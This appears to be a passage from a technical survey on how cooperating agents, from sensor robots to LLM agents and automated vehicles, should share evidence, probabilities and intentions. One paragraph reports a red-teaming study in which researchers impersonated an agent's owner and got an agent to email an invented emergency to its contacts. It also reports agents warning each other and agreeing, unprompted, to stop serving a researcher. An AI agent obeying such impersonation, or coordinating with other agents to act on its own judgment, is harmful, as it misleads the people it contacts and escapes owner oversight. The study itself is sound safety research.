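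Chu and Shen extended the example to test whether this matters for real language models. An order and a product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the team had to decide whether the product met the order. Combining the agents' probabilities with the corrected formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the underlying specifications to a language model, the model was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

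A program that always answered "no" would also have scored about 44, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible under the task's rules. The combined probabilities contained some information, but rarely enough to change the decision. Their log loss was 0.479, lower than the roughly 0.59 that a constant forecast would score.

In a further test, two agents each had a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code, and the digits were informative only as a pair. Chu and Shen varied how much the code revealed across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss from sending probabilities was within 0.020 of the reporting loss in all nine. The smaller model's measured loss differed more from the reporting loss because the model made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence. A designer who knows how the evidence is distributed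 could therefore calculate the loss from sending probabilities in advance, but an agent's own errors may hide it.

### Choosing which evidence to send

If estimates leave out too much, the agents can send evidence, but the sender has to know which evidence the receiver needs. Chu and Shen studied this problem with a lookup task. One agent had a manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another agent knew which code had come up.

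In theory, asking first greatly reduces the number of bits the agents have to send. An agent that does not know the code has to send roughly one bit for every entry in the manual. If the other agent speaks first, it can identify one of 64 codes with 6 bits and get a 1-bit answer.

With messages limited to 64 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases. Sending as much of the manual as would fit gave the right answer in 74. Only seven entries fit, and they included the one needed in 29 cases. In the rest, the model making the final decision had to guess. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods were right every time. Asking therefore helped because the sender learned what was relevant.

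A more compact message can remove the need to ask. Chu and Shen also wrote the manual as a string of hexadecimal digits, each encoding four yes-or-no decisions. Manuals of up to 64 entries then fitted within the limit, and this method matched asking first in all 50 cases tested. It also avoided an exchange that can go wrong. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 conversations and got 35 answers right when asking first, against 37 without asking. It answered correctly in all 16 conversations in which both the code and the relevant entry arrived.

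Delivering the evidence does not guarantee that the receiver can use it. A hexadecimal manual with 1,024 entries fitted within 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read the right decision from it in only 22 of 25 cases. Asking first led to the right decision in all 25. When Chu and Shen gave the model eight times as many tokens for reasoning, it also got all 25 right from the full manual, so it had needed more computation rather than more information.

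Short messages can also require more computation. In the 64-token test, asking first delivered an average of 28 tokens, less than half as many as sending part of the manual. But it required three calls to the model instead of one, and the larger Qwen model processed about 12,200 tokens per case instead of 4,700. Asking first makes sense for robots with a weak radio link and ample computing power, but less so for programs on the same server.

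### When a proposed action is enough

The corridor robots could coordinate by sending only proposed actions. Each robot favours the detour only if its own sensor reads "blocked", so its proposal reveals the reading as well as a risk estimate would. If both robots propose a route and treat each other's proposals as evidence instead of orders, they can work out the best joint action.

This no longer works when different observations lead to the same proposal. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, designed a task in which the agents need to build on each other's messages. Alice and Bob have to choose between action 0 and action 1. Three coin tosses determine the values of b₁, b₂ and b₃, each of which is +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

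p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. On the pooled evidence, p is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 45%, so action 0 is slightly better. Alice and Bob take turns to speak:

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities of action 1 | If they exchange proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70%; Bob learns that b₁ is +1 | Action 1; Bob learns that b₁ is +1 |
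| Bob | 55%; Alice learns that b₂ is −1 | Action 1; Alice learns nothing |
| Alice | 45%; they choose action 0 | Action 1; they choose action 1 |

Alice starts at 70% because she cannot yet use b₃, which matters only in combination with Bob's b₂. Bob would have reported 85% if b₂ had been +1, so she can infer its value from his report of 55%. But he would propose action 1 with either estimate, so she learns nothing from his proposed action, and they could repeat their proposals forever without making progress.

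Exchanging actions leads the agents to choose the worse action whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which is a quarter of the time. The mistake is mild, because the worse action still has a 45% chance of being correct, compared with 55% for the better one. Overall, it reduces the share of correct choices from 72.5% to 70%. With weights of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.16, the same mistake would reduce that share by 7.5 percentage points.

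Shi and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, agents that exchange probabilities take in one more piece of evidence each round until they have used all of it. They also trained small neural networks on a version of the problem with 30 hidden values and five rounds of messages. The networks that exchanged probabilities improved in line with the theory, while those that exchanged actions stopped improving.

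The method works only if b₁ is informative by itself. If its weight were zero, Alice's first estimate would always be 50%, Bob could not learn b₁ from it, and the agents would be stuck like the two with the connectors. A probability conveys more than an action, but neither reveals evidence that is uninformative in isolation.

### Correcting biased probabilities

Alice's and Bob's numbers also have to be calibrated. Shi and colleagues use the same conversation calibration as Collina and colleagues, which requires that in the cases where Bob answers Alice's 70% with 55%, action 1 is correct 55% of the time. A report can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, like the connector agents' 50%, but calibration lets the receiver take an informative report at face value.

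Language models often fall short of this. Shi and colleagues describe two common biases with one equation:

reported probability = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5),

where p is what the sender should report and q is the partner's previous report. The sender is overconfident if c is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. A positive λ represents sycophancy, meaning that the sender leans towards whatever its partner has just reported.

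A moderate bias can reverse the outcome of a conversation. Suppose c is 0.8 and λ is 1. After hearing Alice's 70%, Bob should report 55% but reports 74%. Alice knows that an unbiased Bob would have reported either 55% or 85%. If she assumes he meant 85%, the nearer number, she concludes that b₂ is +1 and calculates a 95% chance that action 1 is correct, when the pooled evidence supports 45%.

A small program could correct for these biases by learning from past conversations how often action 1 was correct after each report. With these biases, Bob can reply to 70% only with 74% or 98%. A record of outcomes would show that action 1 is correct 55% of the time after he replies 74% and 85% of the time after he replies 98%, so the program could replace 74% with 55% and 98% with 85%. Shi and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct probability for any positive c and any λ that keep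 the reports between 0 and 1, provided that the program takes the previous message into account and has enough data. The program cannot distinguish between two observations that produce the same report.

Shi and colleagues then tried the method in a maze. Two agents each saw a different half of the squares in a 6 × 6 grid and had to agree on every move after four rounds of messages. A single wrong move ended the attempt. Small networks trained for the task improved from round to round when they exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged actions. Performance collapsed when the researchers distorted the probabilities with both biases, and the correction restored nearly all of it.

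The results for general-purpose language models were less consistent. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. When the models wrote down their uncorrected probabilities, only GPT-4.1-mini did better than it had with proposed actions, and only slightly. The other three did about the same or worse. After training on 100 other mazes, the correction at least doubled every model's success rate compared with its uncorrected probabilities.

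Some of that gain had little to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues compared their correction with a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. The crude rule worked about as well for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5, the learned correction was slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that it had captured something about the model's uncertainty. All four models still did far worse than the small networks trained specifically on mazes.

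Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer, although a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer. With ten samples per message, this method helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did. It did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose answers agreed with one another more often than their accuracy justified.

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send their full written responses instead of a few numbers. Success fell almost to zero, even though GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole grid. Chu and Shen found that language models do better with evidence than with probabilities, but in their experiments a program copied selected facts into a fixed format. The maze agents received free text that might mix observations with reasoning and guesses, which may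 explain the difference. Together, the results favour sending evidence in a form that the receiver can easily extract, and they give no reason to expect longer messages to be better.

### How much is known about sharing warnings

These experiments use tasks with known probabilities and a correct answer. There is much less evidence on agents that warn each other about risks in open-ended work.

*Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) studied a related situation with human players. Teams of two to four people had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects in a simulated building and carry them to a goal area. Each player had a sensor that sometimes gave wrong danger readings, and the player knew how reliable it was. With one click, a player could send a reading and the probability that it was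 correct.

Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects (a correlation of −0.28), but a higher share of what they collected was dangerous (0.30). The number of dangerous objects they collected was almost unrelated to the number of messages (0.05). This pattern would make sense if comparing readings saved the players from carrying harmless objects but took up time. However, there were only 20 sessions, so correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The message counts also included messages about who was doing what, so the result is at best indirect evidence for sharing risk estimates.

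*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct observation in AI agents. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in language-model agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira agreed to stop following such requests from the researcher.

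Nobody had told the agents to warn each other. Along with its verdict, Doug's message listed the researcher's successive requests and said that Doug had received the same request. Mira could therefore compare this evidence with its own experience instead of relying on Doug's opinion. This is a single observation with no comparison group, and Shapira and colleagues describe their experiments as simple case studies that are not robust. It shows that an agent can send such a warning and that the warning can change what another agent commits to doing. How often agents send warnings, and how often the warnings are correct, is unknown.

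Another incident with the same two agents resembles the case of two robots with one sensor. A researcher emailed both agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the email, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked the claim by asking the owner's chat account, one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. Both assessments relied on the same source, so the second added little to the first. Warnings can also be deliberately false, as when a researcher posing as an owner got an agent to email an invented emergency to all its contacts.

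### A rule for choosing the message

In all the cases above, the sender can test a message by comparing the observations that would lead it to send that message. If the best joint action is the same for all of them, whatever the receiver may have seen, the message is detailed enough for the decision. If the best joint action could differ, the sender should choose a more detailed message.

A designer can apply the test as follows:

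- Send the evidence itself when it is small enough and the receiver can interpret it. Label each item with its source so that nobody counts it twice.
- If the evidence is too large or too specialised, send its likelihood ratio, or send an estimate together with the prior and any shared evidence behind it. This requires evidence that is independent given the true state, and a sender whose past reports have proved calibrated or whose biases the receiver can correct.
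- If the relevance of the evidence depends on something only the receiver knows, let the receiver ask first. Where a compact message can hold everything, send that instead, as long as the receiver has enough computing power to use it.
- Send only a proposed action when each proposal reveals all that the receiver needs to know about the evidence, or when the agents accept that they may settle on a worse plan in return for acting together.

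## Telling each other what one intends to do

Suppose two vehicles want to join a motorway, and the traffic has a front gap and a rear gap. The team gets 10 if they take different gaps and −10 if they head for the same one. Both vehicles see the traffic perfectly, so their beliefs about it match. They may still choose the same gap, because it makes no difference which vehicle takes which. If each picks at random, they clash half the time and earn 0 on average, and more evidence about the traffic would not help.

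The agents need to know each other's intentions. One message, "I'm taking the front gap", is enough to earn the full reward of 10 if the sender keeps to it. A rule fixed in advance would also work, such as the numbering of joint actions that Kundu and colleagues use to break ties, but designers cannot foresee every situation.

A vehicle may sincerely announce that it will take the front gap, then change its plan when it hears from its partner, making the announcement false. A report that a corridor is blocked stays true or false after the receiver acts on it, because what the robots say does not affect whether the corridor is blocked.

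### Learning what to say

Engineers can decide in advance what agents' messages mean, or let the agents work it out during training. Foerster and co-authors introduced DIAL, an influential early method of the second kind, in 2016. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that DIAL connects the network that writes one agent's messages to the networks the other agents use to choose actions. During training, corrections to the receiver's network pass back through the message to the sender, so the sender learns to write more useful messages.

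It can be difficult to train agents to tell each other what they intend to do. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to reach two different goals on a grid, using a one-bit message whose meaning the agents had to invent. On a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything, they succeeded 89.4% of the time. They still succeeded 88.6% of the time when every message was replaced with 0, presumably because each could watch where the other was going. A larger vocabulary made training harder, and with more than three possible messages per step, no version reliably reached even a 1% success rate.

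### Sharing an imagined future

The messages in DIAL and its early successors describe what an agent sees or has seen. Kim and colleagues wanted messages to work more like a car's indicator, which tells other drivers what the car is about to do. Their method, Intention Sharing, has five steps:

1. The agent predicts what the other agents will do next, based on its own observation.
2. It predicts how those actions and its own will change what it observes.
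3. It feeds the predicted observation into its policy to find out what it would do next. By repeating the first three steps, it builds up an imagined trajectory.
4. It compresses the trajectory into a message, giving more weight to some steps than to others.
5. It sends the message, which the other agents use in choosing their next actions.

The compression in step 4 uses a technique called attention. The message is

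m = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_H v_H,

where v_h is an encoded version of step h of the trajectory, H is the number of steps and the weights α add up to 1. A step gets more weight if it matches the messages the agent has just received. In traffic, for example, an agent could learn to emphasise the moment at which its path crosses another vehicle's.

The two predictors learn by comparing their predictions with what happens. The policy learns from a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of actions and receives all agents' information during training. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the message to improve the actions of the agents that use it. The message is only a forecast, because nothing in the training directly rewards an agent for following the trajectory it imagined.

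Kim and colleagues tested Intention Sharing on three tasks. In one, two to four predators had to catch prey at nine fixed positions, and the team of four had to attack each prey in pairs. In another, three agents had to reach assigned landmarks without colliding. In the third, three or four vehicles crossed a junction, and each could see the others' positions but not their routes. The researchers compared Intention Sharing with agents that did not communicate, with DIAL and two later methods, and with agents that sent only their latest observation and action. Intention Sharing did best on average over ten training runs.

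Sending the latest observation and action did about as well as not communicating at all. Kim and colleagues attribute this to each message arriving one time step late. Another likely reason is that the agents could already see most of what such a message contained. The junction vehicles could not, however, see where the others were going.

Hill and colleagues later tried a similar design on larger grids, where each agent could see only two squares away:

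| Success rate | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-bit learned message | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Message based on an imagined trajectory | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The gap is large, but the trajectory message had eight symbols with eight possible values each, or 24 bits instead of one. More capacity alone had not helped the learned messages, so the structure of the new design probably mattered. However, no experiment sent an encoded observation in the same 24 bits, which would have shown whether the benefit came from the imagined future. The zeros also look suspicious, because two agents moving at random on the smaller grid would land on both goals at once in roughly 3% of attempts. The agents without communication had apparently learned to do worse than chance.

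### When reacting to a message makes it false

Suppose both vehicles at the motorway announce that they will take the front gap. Each receives the other's announcement and switches to the rear gap. Both announcements are now false, and the vehicles' plans still conflict. If they announce their new plans and react again, both return to the front gap. Vehicles that run the same program are especially prone to this because they react in the same way.

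Agents that tell each other their intentions can mislead each other without meaning to. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls this "message deceiving". In its example, two agents at a crossroads both announce that they will wait. Each concludes that the way is free and goes, and they collide. If they had ignored the messages, both would have waited and only lost time.

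Some randomness would help. If each of the two vehicles at the motorway switched gaps with a probability of one half, exactly one would switch half the time, which would resolve the conflict. But one conflict in eight would remain after three rounds, which is too many for vehicles about to merge.

### Letting intentions flow one way

Liu and colleagues solve the problem by making one agent the leader and the other the follower. The leader chooses an action, announces it and keeps to it. The follower then chooses its own action knowing what the leader will do. At the motorway, the leader takes the front gap and the follower takes the rear one.

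With more than two agents, the method must find a suitable order for each situation. Every agent distributes a total weight of 1 among the others according to how much its decision depends on each of them. An agent's score is the weight it receives minus the weight it gives out, and the agent with the highest score becomes a leader.

Suppose vehicle B gives a weight of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C, C gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and A gives 0.5 to each of the others. The scores are 0.5 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.4 for C, so A leads. B and C both depend most on A, so they become its followers. In a larger group, followers can have their own followers, and agents that depend little on the existing leaders can form separate trees, which is why Liu and colleagues call the structure a forest. No chain of followers loops back to its leader, so an agent's announcement can't cause a change that makes the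 announcement false.

Leaders send their intentions to followers and not the reverse, but all the agents exchange encoded observations, so a leader can consider its followers' evidence before it decides.

Liu and colleagues tested the forest on a hunting task in which eight predators on a 10 × 10 grid could each see only the 5 × 5 area around them. Two neighbouring predators had to strike at the same moment, and the team lost points if one struck alone. The forest learned the task reliably at every penalty they tried, while Intention Sharing failed to solve it. The forest also won more often than the other methods on four maps from the strategy game StarCraft II.

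In the StarCraft battles, passing intentions down a simple line, in which each agent heard from those before it, worked better than schemes in which agents reacted to each other's intentions. This supports the idea that mutual reactions caused the trouble. In the hunting task with a high penalty, agents using the line learned faster at first than those using the forest, but the forest did better in the end. A random order did poorly on that task, so one-way communication was not enough by itself.

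Sharing intentions this way causes delay because every follower has to wait for its leader to decide. In a line of ten agents, the last one waits for nine decisions. The designers can limit the depth of the forest to save time, but if they make it too shallow, the agents share too little to coordinate.

### Revising intentions before acting

Agents can also react to each other's intentions several times before anyone acts. *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to stock trading. Each agent had to buy or sell a fixed amount of one stock within a day, and all the agents shared the same cash. If too many bought before the others had sold enough, the cash ran out and the agents missed good prices.

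At every time step, each agent announces how much it intends to trade, hears what the others intend and revises its plan. After a fixed number of rounds of this, usually three, the agents carry out their latest intentions. Fang and colleagues criticise Intention Sharing because its agents cannot respond to a message until the next time step.

To make the revisions useful, the training rewards each round for improving on the one before. If Q(a_k) is the estimated value of carrying out the joint action from round k, that round's reward is

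Q(a_k) − Q(a_{k−1}).

Q is set to 0 before the first round, so these rewards add up to the value of the final joint action. An agent therefore gains nothing by replacing one clash with another.

One version of the new system used the same communication network as TarMAC, an earlier method, and changed only what the agents sent and how they revised it, so comparing the two shows the effect of those changes. In six tests on Chinese and American share prices, the new version improved the average trading price by between 1.2 and 5.9 hundredths of a percentage point more than TarMAC. It also cut the time spent without cash by more than half in every test, for example from 2.56% to 1.23% in the Chinese test from late 2018.

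The agents' intentions changed less with each round, and more than three rounds brought little further benefit. But the intentions are not guaranteed to settle. In the final round, each agent still reacts to what the others intended one round earlier, so the last changes could conflict. A small mismatch matters little when agents can trade slightly more or less, and the market simulation scaled purchases down if they exceeded the available cash. For choices that can't be adjusted this way, such as which of two vehicles takes a gap in traffic, it seems safer to have a leader or a planning method that guarantees matching actions.

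### Intentions in traffic

SAE J3216, a standard that defines terms for cooperative driving, distinguishes between sharing status, sharing intent and seeking agreement. A vehicle shares status when it reports its position or what it sees, shares intent when it reports what it plans to do, and seeks agreement when it proposes a plan that the others can accept or reject. A vehicle that sends "I'm taking the front gap" is still free to change its plan, while one that sends "I'll take the front gap if you take the rear one" is asking for a commitment. Vehicles can still break commitments, as teams of coding agents sometimes do, but both sides know what they agreed to.

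*MAPPO-PIS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard's concept of intent sharing as a reason for growing interest in the subject. The paper's system is for automated vehicles joining a motorway alongside human drivers. Each vehicle picks a manoeuvre, such as speeding up or changing lane, and works out the path it would follow over the next eight time steps. It shares that path, and a safety module checks it for collisions.

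The module checks the vehicles in order of priority. A vehicle gets higher priority if it is on the merging lane, close to the end of that lane or close behind another vehicle, and a small random number breaks ties. If a vehicle's path conflicts with a neighbour's, the module replaces that vehicle's manoeuvre with the one that maximises the smallest gap over the next eight steps. Checking the vehicles one at a time serves much the same purpose as the leader-follower order, because two vehicles do not swap plans at the same moment.

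Guo and colleagues tested three to six automated vehicles among as many simulated human drivers. Collisions occurred in 1% of time steps with intent sharing and the safety module, and in 3% when the same learning algorithm ran without them. (Another passage gives 2% instead of 1%.) When the human drivers varied from timid to aggressive, the rates were 4% with both and 9% without them. The vehicles with both also drove about 2 metres per second more slowly on average, which may have helped. Because the comparison removed intent sharing and the safety module together, the improvement may have come mainly from the module.

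*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) leaves more of the coordination to learning. Vehicles first exchange encoded observations and the probabilities they gave to each possible action at the previous step. They then predict what they will observe over the next two steps and send the probabilities of their actions at each. A vehicle can therefore tell others that it will probably slow down but may change lane.

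The vehicles drove in a simulator with sensors that could detect others up to 80 metres away. Parada and colleagues compared IntNet with no communication and with three methods that mainly share encoded observations. The figures are the percentages of 100 test runs in which every automated vehicle reached its destination:

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
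| IC3Net | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

IntNet's advantage was largest in lane merging, where vehicles most need to know each other's plans. At the intersection, vehicles using CommNet did much worse than vehicles that did not communicate, so communication can hurt performance. IntNet also handled crowding better. With ten vehicles at the intersection, at least one collision occurred in 5.2% of IntNet runs, compared with 15.4% for IC3Net.

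A learned scheduler decided which vehicles should communicate with each other. It used only 41% of the possible connections, and its success rate was 88.2%, about the same as the 86.3% reached when every vehicle communicated with all others within range. In the lane-merging task, performance fell when vehicles predicted more than two steps ahead, probably because each prediction builds on the errors of the one before.

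These results come from comparing whole systems that differ in several ways. MAGIC is perhaps the closest comparison because it also learns which agents to connect, and IntNet beats it by 14 to 27 percentage points. But Parada and colleagues do not report results for IntNet without the intention messages, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from those messages.

### What to reveal when plans still conflict

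*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes how vehicles with conflicting plans can trace the conflict back to the reasons behind it and reveal more only as they need to. They exchange observations first, then parts of their plans and finally their goals.

Suppose one car wants to move right while the car beside it wants to stay where it is:

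- **Observations.** The car on the right may not have seen a broken-down lorry ahead in the other lane. Once it knows about the lorry, it may slow down without further discussion.
- **Parts of the plan.** If both have seen the lorry, the car on the left can say that it will move over within the next 200 metres. The other car can then adjust its speed without knowing the rest of the route.
- **Goals.** If neither car can easily give way, they can compare why each needs the space. One may have to take the next exit while the other only wants to keep up its speed.

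This order makes sense because a conflict caused by missing evidence can disappear without either car giving anything up. Exchanging plans may require one of them to adjust, and exchanging goals may require them to decide whose goal matters more. Goals can also be private. But following this order takes time, so a car 50 metres from the lorry should probably announce its intention immediately.

### Missing information or conflicting beliefs?

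Most of these experiments test what happens when agents lack information. The hunters saw only nearby squares, and the vehicles at the junction did not know each other's routes. But what the agents saw was generally accurate. The set-ups did not include conflicts in which one robot's sensor reads "clear" and the other's reads "blocked".

The agents also learned together in the same simulator, which gave them similar expectations and a shared understanding of their messages. The experiments measured rewards, arrivals and collisions, but none measured what the agents believed before and after a message, or compared their joint action with the best action given their pooled evidence. The results therefore show that sharing plans can help agents that know too little, but they provide much less evidence about agents that are confidently wrong.

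A direct test would use agents whose sensors sometimes err, or agents trained separately so that they start from different priors. Suppose the leader at the motorway wrongly believes that the front gap is clear, while the follower can see a motorcycle in it. The leader announces the front gap, and the follower takes the rear one. Their intentions are compatible and both vehicles carry them out, but the leader hits the motorcycle. To prevent this, the follower has to report the motorcycle. Announcing intentions again would not help, because the leader already expects the follower to take the rear gap.

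## Choosing the same action while beliefs still differ

Two robots can act together without holding the same belief. In the corridor example, the corridor is the better route as long as the chance of a blockage is below 20%, so a robot that puts the chance at 2% and one that puts it at 11% will both choose it. Kundu and colleagues based a planning method on this fact. Before acting, each robot works out whether its partner is certain to choose the same joint action, and the robots share observations only if they cannot be sure.

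### Three checks before acting

The method applies to two robots that once had the same information and have since made observations that they have not shared. Neither knows what the other has seen, but each knows what the other's sensor could have reported. A procedure called VERIFYAC takes each robot through three checks:

1. The robot finds the best joint action given everything it has observed.
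2. It goes through every observation its partner might have made. For each one, it works out what the partner would believe and which joint action the partner would choose.
3. It goes through every observation it might have made itself, including those it did not make, and works out what it would have chosen after each. Its partner has to consider all of these, because it doesn't know which one is real.

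If the same joint action comes out every time, both robots carry it out and send nothing.

When a robot reconstructs its partner's belief, it starts from the evidence they share and adds only the observation it supposes the partner made. It leaves out its own observation, which the partner lacks.

An example with unequal sensors shows why a robot must also consider the observations it did not make. Suppose the prior chance of a blockage is 10%, robot A's sensor is right 70% of the time and robot B's is right 60% of the time. B's estimate will be 6.9% or 14.3%, so B favours the corridor whatever it reads. If A reads "clear", it also favours the corridor and knows that B does. But B can't be sure that A favours the corridor, because a "blocked" reading would have raised A's estimate to 20.6% and made it choose the detour. A works this out by considering both of its own possible readings, so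 it sends B the actual one. B does not need to reply, since both of its possible readings still favour the corridor.

A can stop here, without considering what B thinks A thinks B will do and so on, because the last two checks use only the sensor models and the evidence that both robots share. B goes through the same two lists of observations in the opposite order and gets the same result. When the checks succeed, the joint action is common knowledge, even though neither robot knows what the other believes.

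### Sharing when a check fails

If the checks fail, a second procedure, ENFORCEAC, makes the robots share some of their observations and repeat the checks. This happens in the original corridor example, where the prior is 10% and both sensors are right 70% of the time. A "clear" reading favours the corridor and a "blocked" reading favours the detour, so the checks fail whatever the robots have read, and each robot sends its reading to the other. They then take the best route given both readings, which is the corridor when the readings differ. This earns them 7.7 on average instead of 0.6.

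The robots also exchange readings when both have read "clear", which happens 45% of the time. They would have taken the corridor together anyway, but neither could have known that in advance.

Robots that have been out of contact for longer have more observations to share. They can send a few at a time, repeat the checks after each exchange and stop as soon as these succeed, even if their beliefs still differ. Kundu and colleagues prove that the process always ends, since at worst the robots share all their observations. Both robots then select the same joint action, which each considers best given its own belief. A fixed rule such as "always take the corridor" would also make them choose the same action, but without using what they had seen.

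The guarantee requires two robots with the same reward, each of which knows the other's sensor model and past actions. It also requires that the sensors err independently given the true state and that every message arrives. Kundu and colleagues leave larger teams to future work. Computation also grows quickly with time out of contact. Over five steps, a sensor with two possible readings can produce 32 different sequences of readings, and a sensor with ten can produce 100,000.

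Wu, Zilberstein and Chen published an earlier method for agents with different information in 2011. As Shimron and Indelman describe it, the agents choose actions using only the information they all share. If an agent observes something that contradicts this information, the agents exchange all their unshared information, so their beliefs match again. Contradictory beliefs therefore always lead to communication, whereas VERIFYAC allows them to remain if they support the same action. Agents using the older method can also fail to use evidence. Corridor robots that planned from the 10% prior alone would always take the corridor and earn 7 on average, unless they treated a "blocked" reading as a contradiction.

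### Accepting some risk of a mismatch

A single unlikely observation can make VERIFYAC fail, so Kundu and colleagues offer a relaxed version, R-VERIFYAC, that weighs observations by probability. For each joint action, a robot adds up the probabilities of the observations that would favour that action, once for its partner's possible observations and once for its own. The robot can stay silent if, in both cases, its chosen action has either the highest total or a total above 1 − ε. The designer sets ε, and a higher value allows more risk.

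In the corridor with a 10% prior, a sensor reads "clear" 66% of the time and "blocked" 34% of the time. Suppose ε is 0.3, so the threshold is 70%. A robot that reads "clear" favours the corridor, which has the highest total, so it stays silent. A robot that reads "blocked" favours the detour, whose total of 34% is neither the highest nor above 70%, so it sends its reading, and its partner then sends its own. The robots now exchange readings only when at least one has read "blocked", which happens 55% of the time, and they still never split up.

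But if ε is 0.7, the threshold is 30% and the detour also passes. Neither robot sends anything, so they split up whenever their readings differ, which is 42% of the time, and their average payoff falls back to 0.6. ε is therefore a poor guide to how often the robots will fail to coordinate, and a small change in it can have a large effect. A formula from Kundu and colleagues is a better guide. It sets the risk of a mismatch equal to the total probability of the other actions that also pass. For a robot that has read "clear", this is 0 when ε is 0.3 and 34% when ε is 0.7.

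Another version, R-VERIFYAC-SIMP, saves computation by starting with some of the possible observations and adding more until one action is certain to have the highest total. Cameras can produce far too many images for a robot to list, so the robot estimates the totals from random samples.

### Rescue and mapping experiments

Kundu and colleagues first simulated two robots looking for disaster victims on a grid. Each robot could see only its own cell, and its sensor was wrong 25% of the time. The robots had to reduce their uncertainty about where the victims were. These are the average results for 200 time steps when every cell started with a 50% chance of containing a victim:

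| Method | Messages | Steps with different joint actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 400 | 0 | 1.2 seconds |
| Share nothing | 0 | 179 | 1.3 seconds |
| ENFORCEAC | 238 | 0 | 17.8 seconds |
| Relaxed version, ε = 0.3 | 215 | 0 | 23.1 seconds |
| Relaxed version, ε = 0.9 | 175 | About 0 | 408.6 seconds |
| Relaxed version with fewer observations, ε = 0.9 | 182 | About 0 | 147.2 seconds |

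With ENFORCEAC, the robots chose the same action in every run, as the theory requires. Across three kinds of starting belief, they sent between 37.5% and 40.5% fewer messages than with full sharing. The paper's text gives the reduction as 40–60%, which does not match its table. The robots sometimes went five steps without communicating, but they needed at least ten times as much computation. The relaxed version needed even more, because robots that communicate less have more possible histories to consider.

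The second experiment used camera data from real wheeled robots. Two robots had to map a building while keeping track of their own positions, and they could share some of the landmarks they had seen. The researchers used the relaxed version with random samples and averaged the results over 30 runs:

| Method | Rounds of communication | Landmark observations sent | Planning sessions with different joint actions |
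|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 24.0 | 448 | 0% |
| Relaxed version, ε = 0.2 | 15.5 | 367 | 23.6% |
| Relaxed version, ε = 0.75 | 14.3 | 349 | 25.1% |
| Relaxed version, ε = 0.9 | 13.8 | 342 | 31.0% |
| Share nothing | 0 | 0 | 38.2% |

These results are much weaker. Even with the strictest setting, the robots chose different joint actions in almost a quarter of their planning sessions, although they sent 82% as much data as robots that shared everything. One reason may be that they drew too few samples. In one session the paper illustrates, the robot drew ten. By the paper's formula, a total estimated from ten samples can be off by up to 43 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing this to 10 points would take 185 samples.

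Robots that shared more data also scored higher, but this does not show that they made better decisions. The score mainly measured how certain each robot was about the two robots' final positions. A robot with more data would usually be more certain even if neither robot had moved any differently.

### Acting together and wrongly

Suppose the prior chance that the corridor is blocked is 5% instead of 10%. A robot's estimate is then 2.2% after a "clear" reading and 10.9% after a "blocked" one. Both are below 20%, so the corridor is the better choice whichever reading a robot gets. VERIFYAC succeeds, and the robots set off without exchanging a message.

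But if both robots have read "blocked", the chance of a blockage given their pooled evidence is 22.3%, which favours the detour. The robots have coordinated on the wrong route because it is the best choice given what each knows on its own. VERIFYAC can't detect this mistake because it never combines the two readings. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns each robot's own belief, not the belief the robots would reach by sharing everything.

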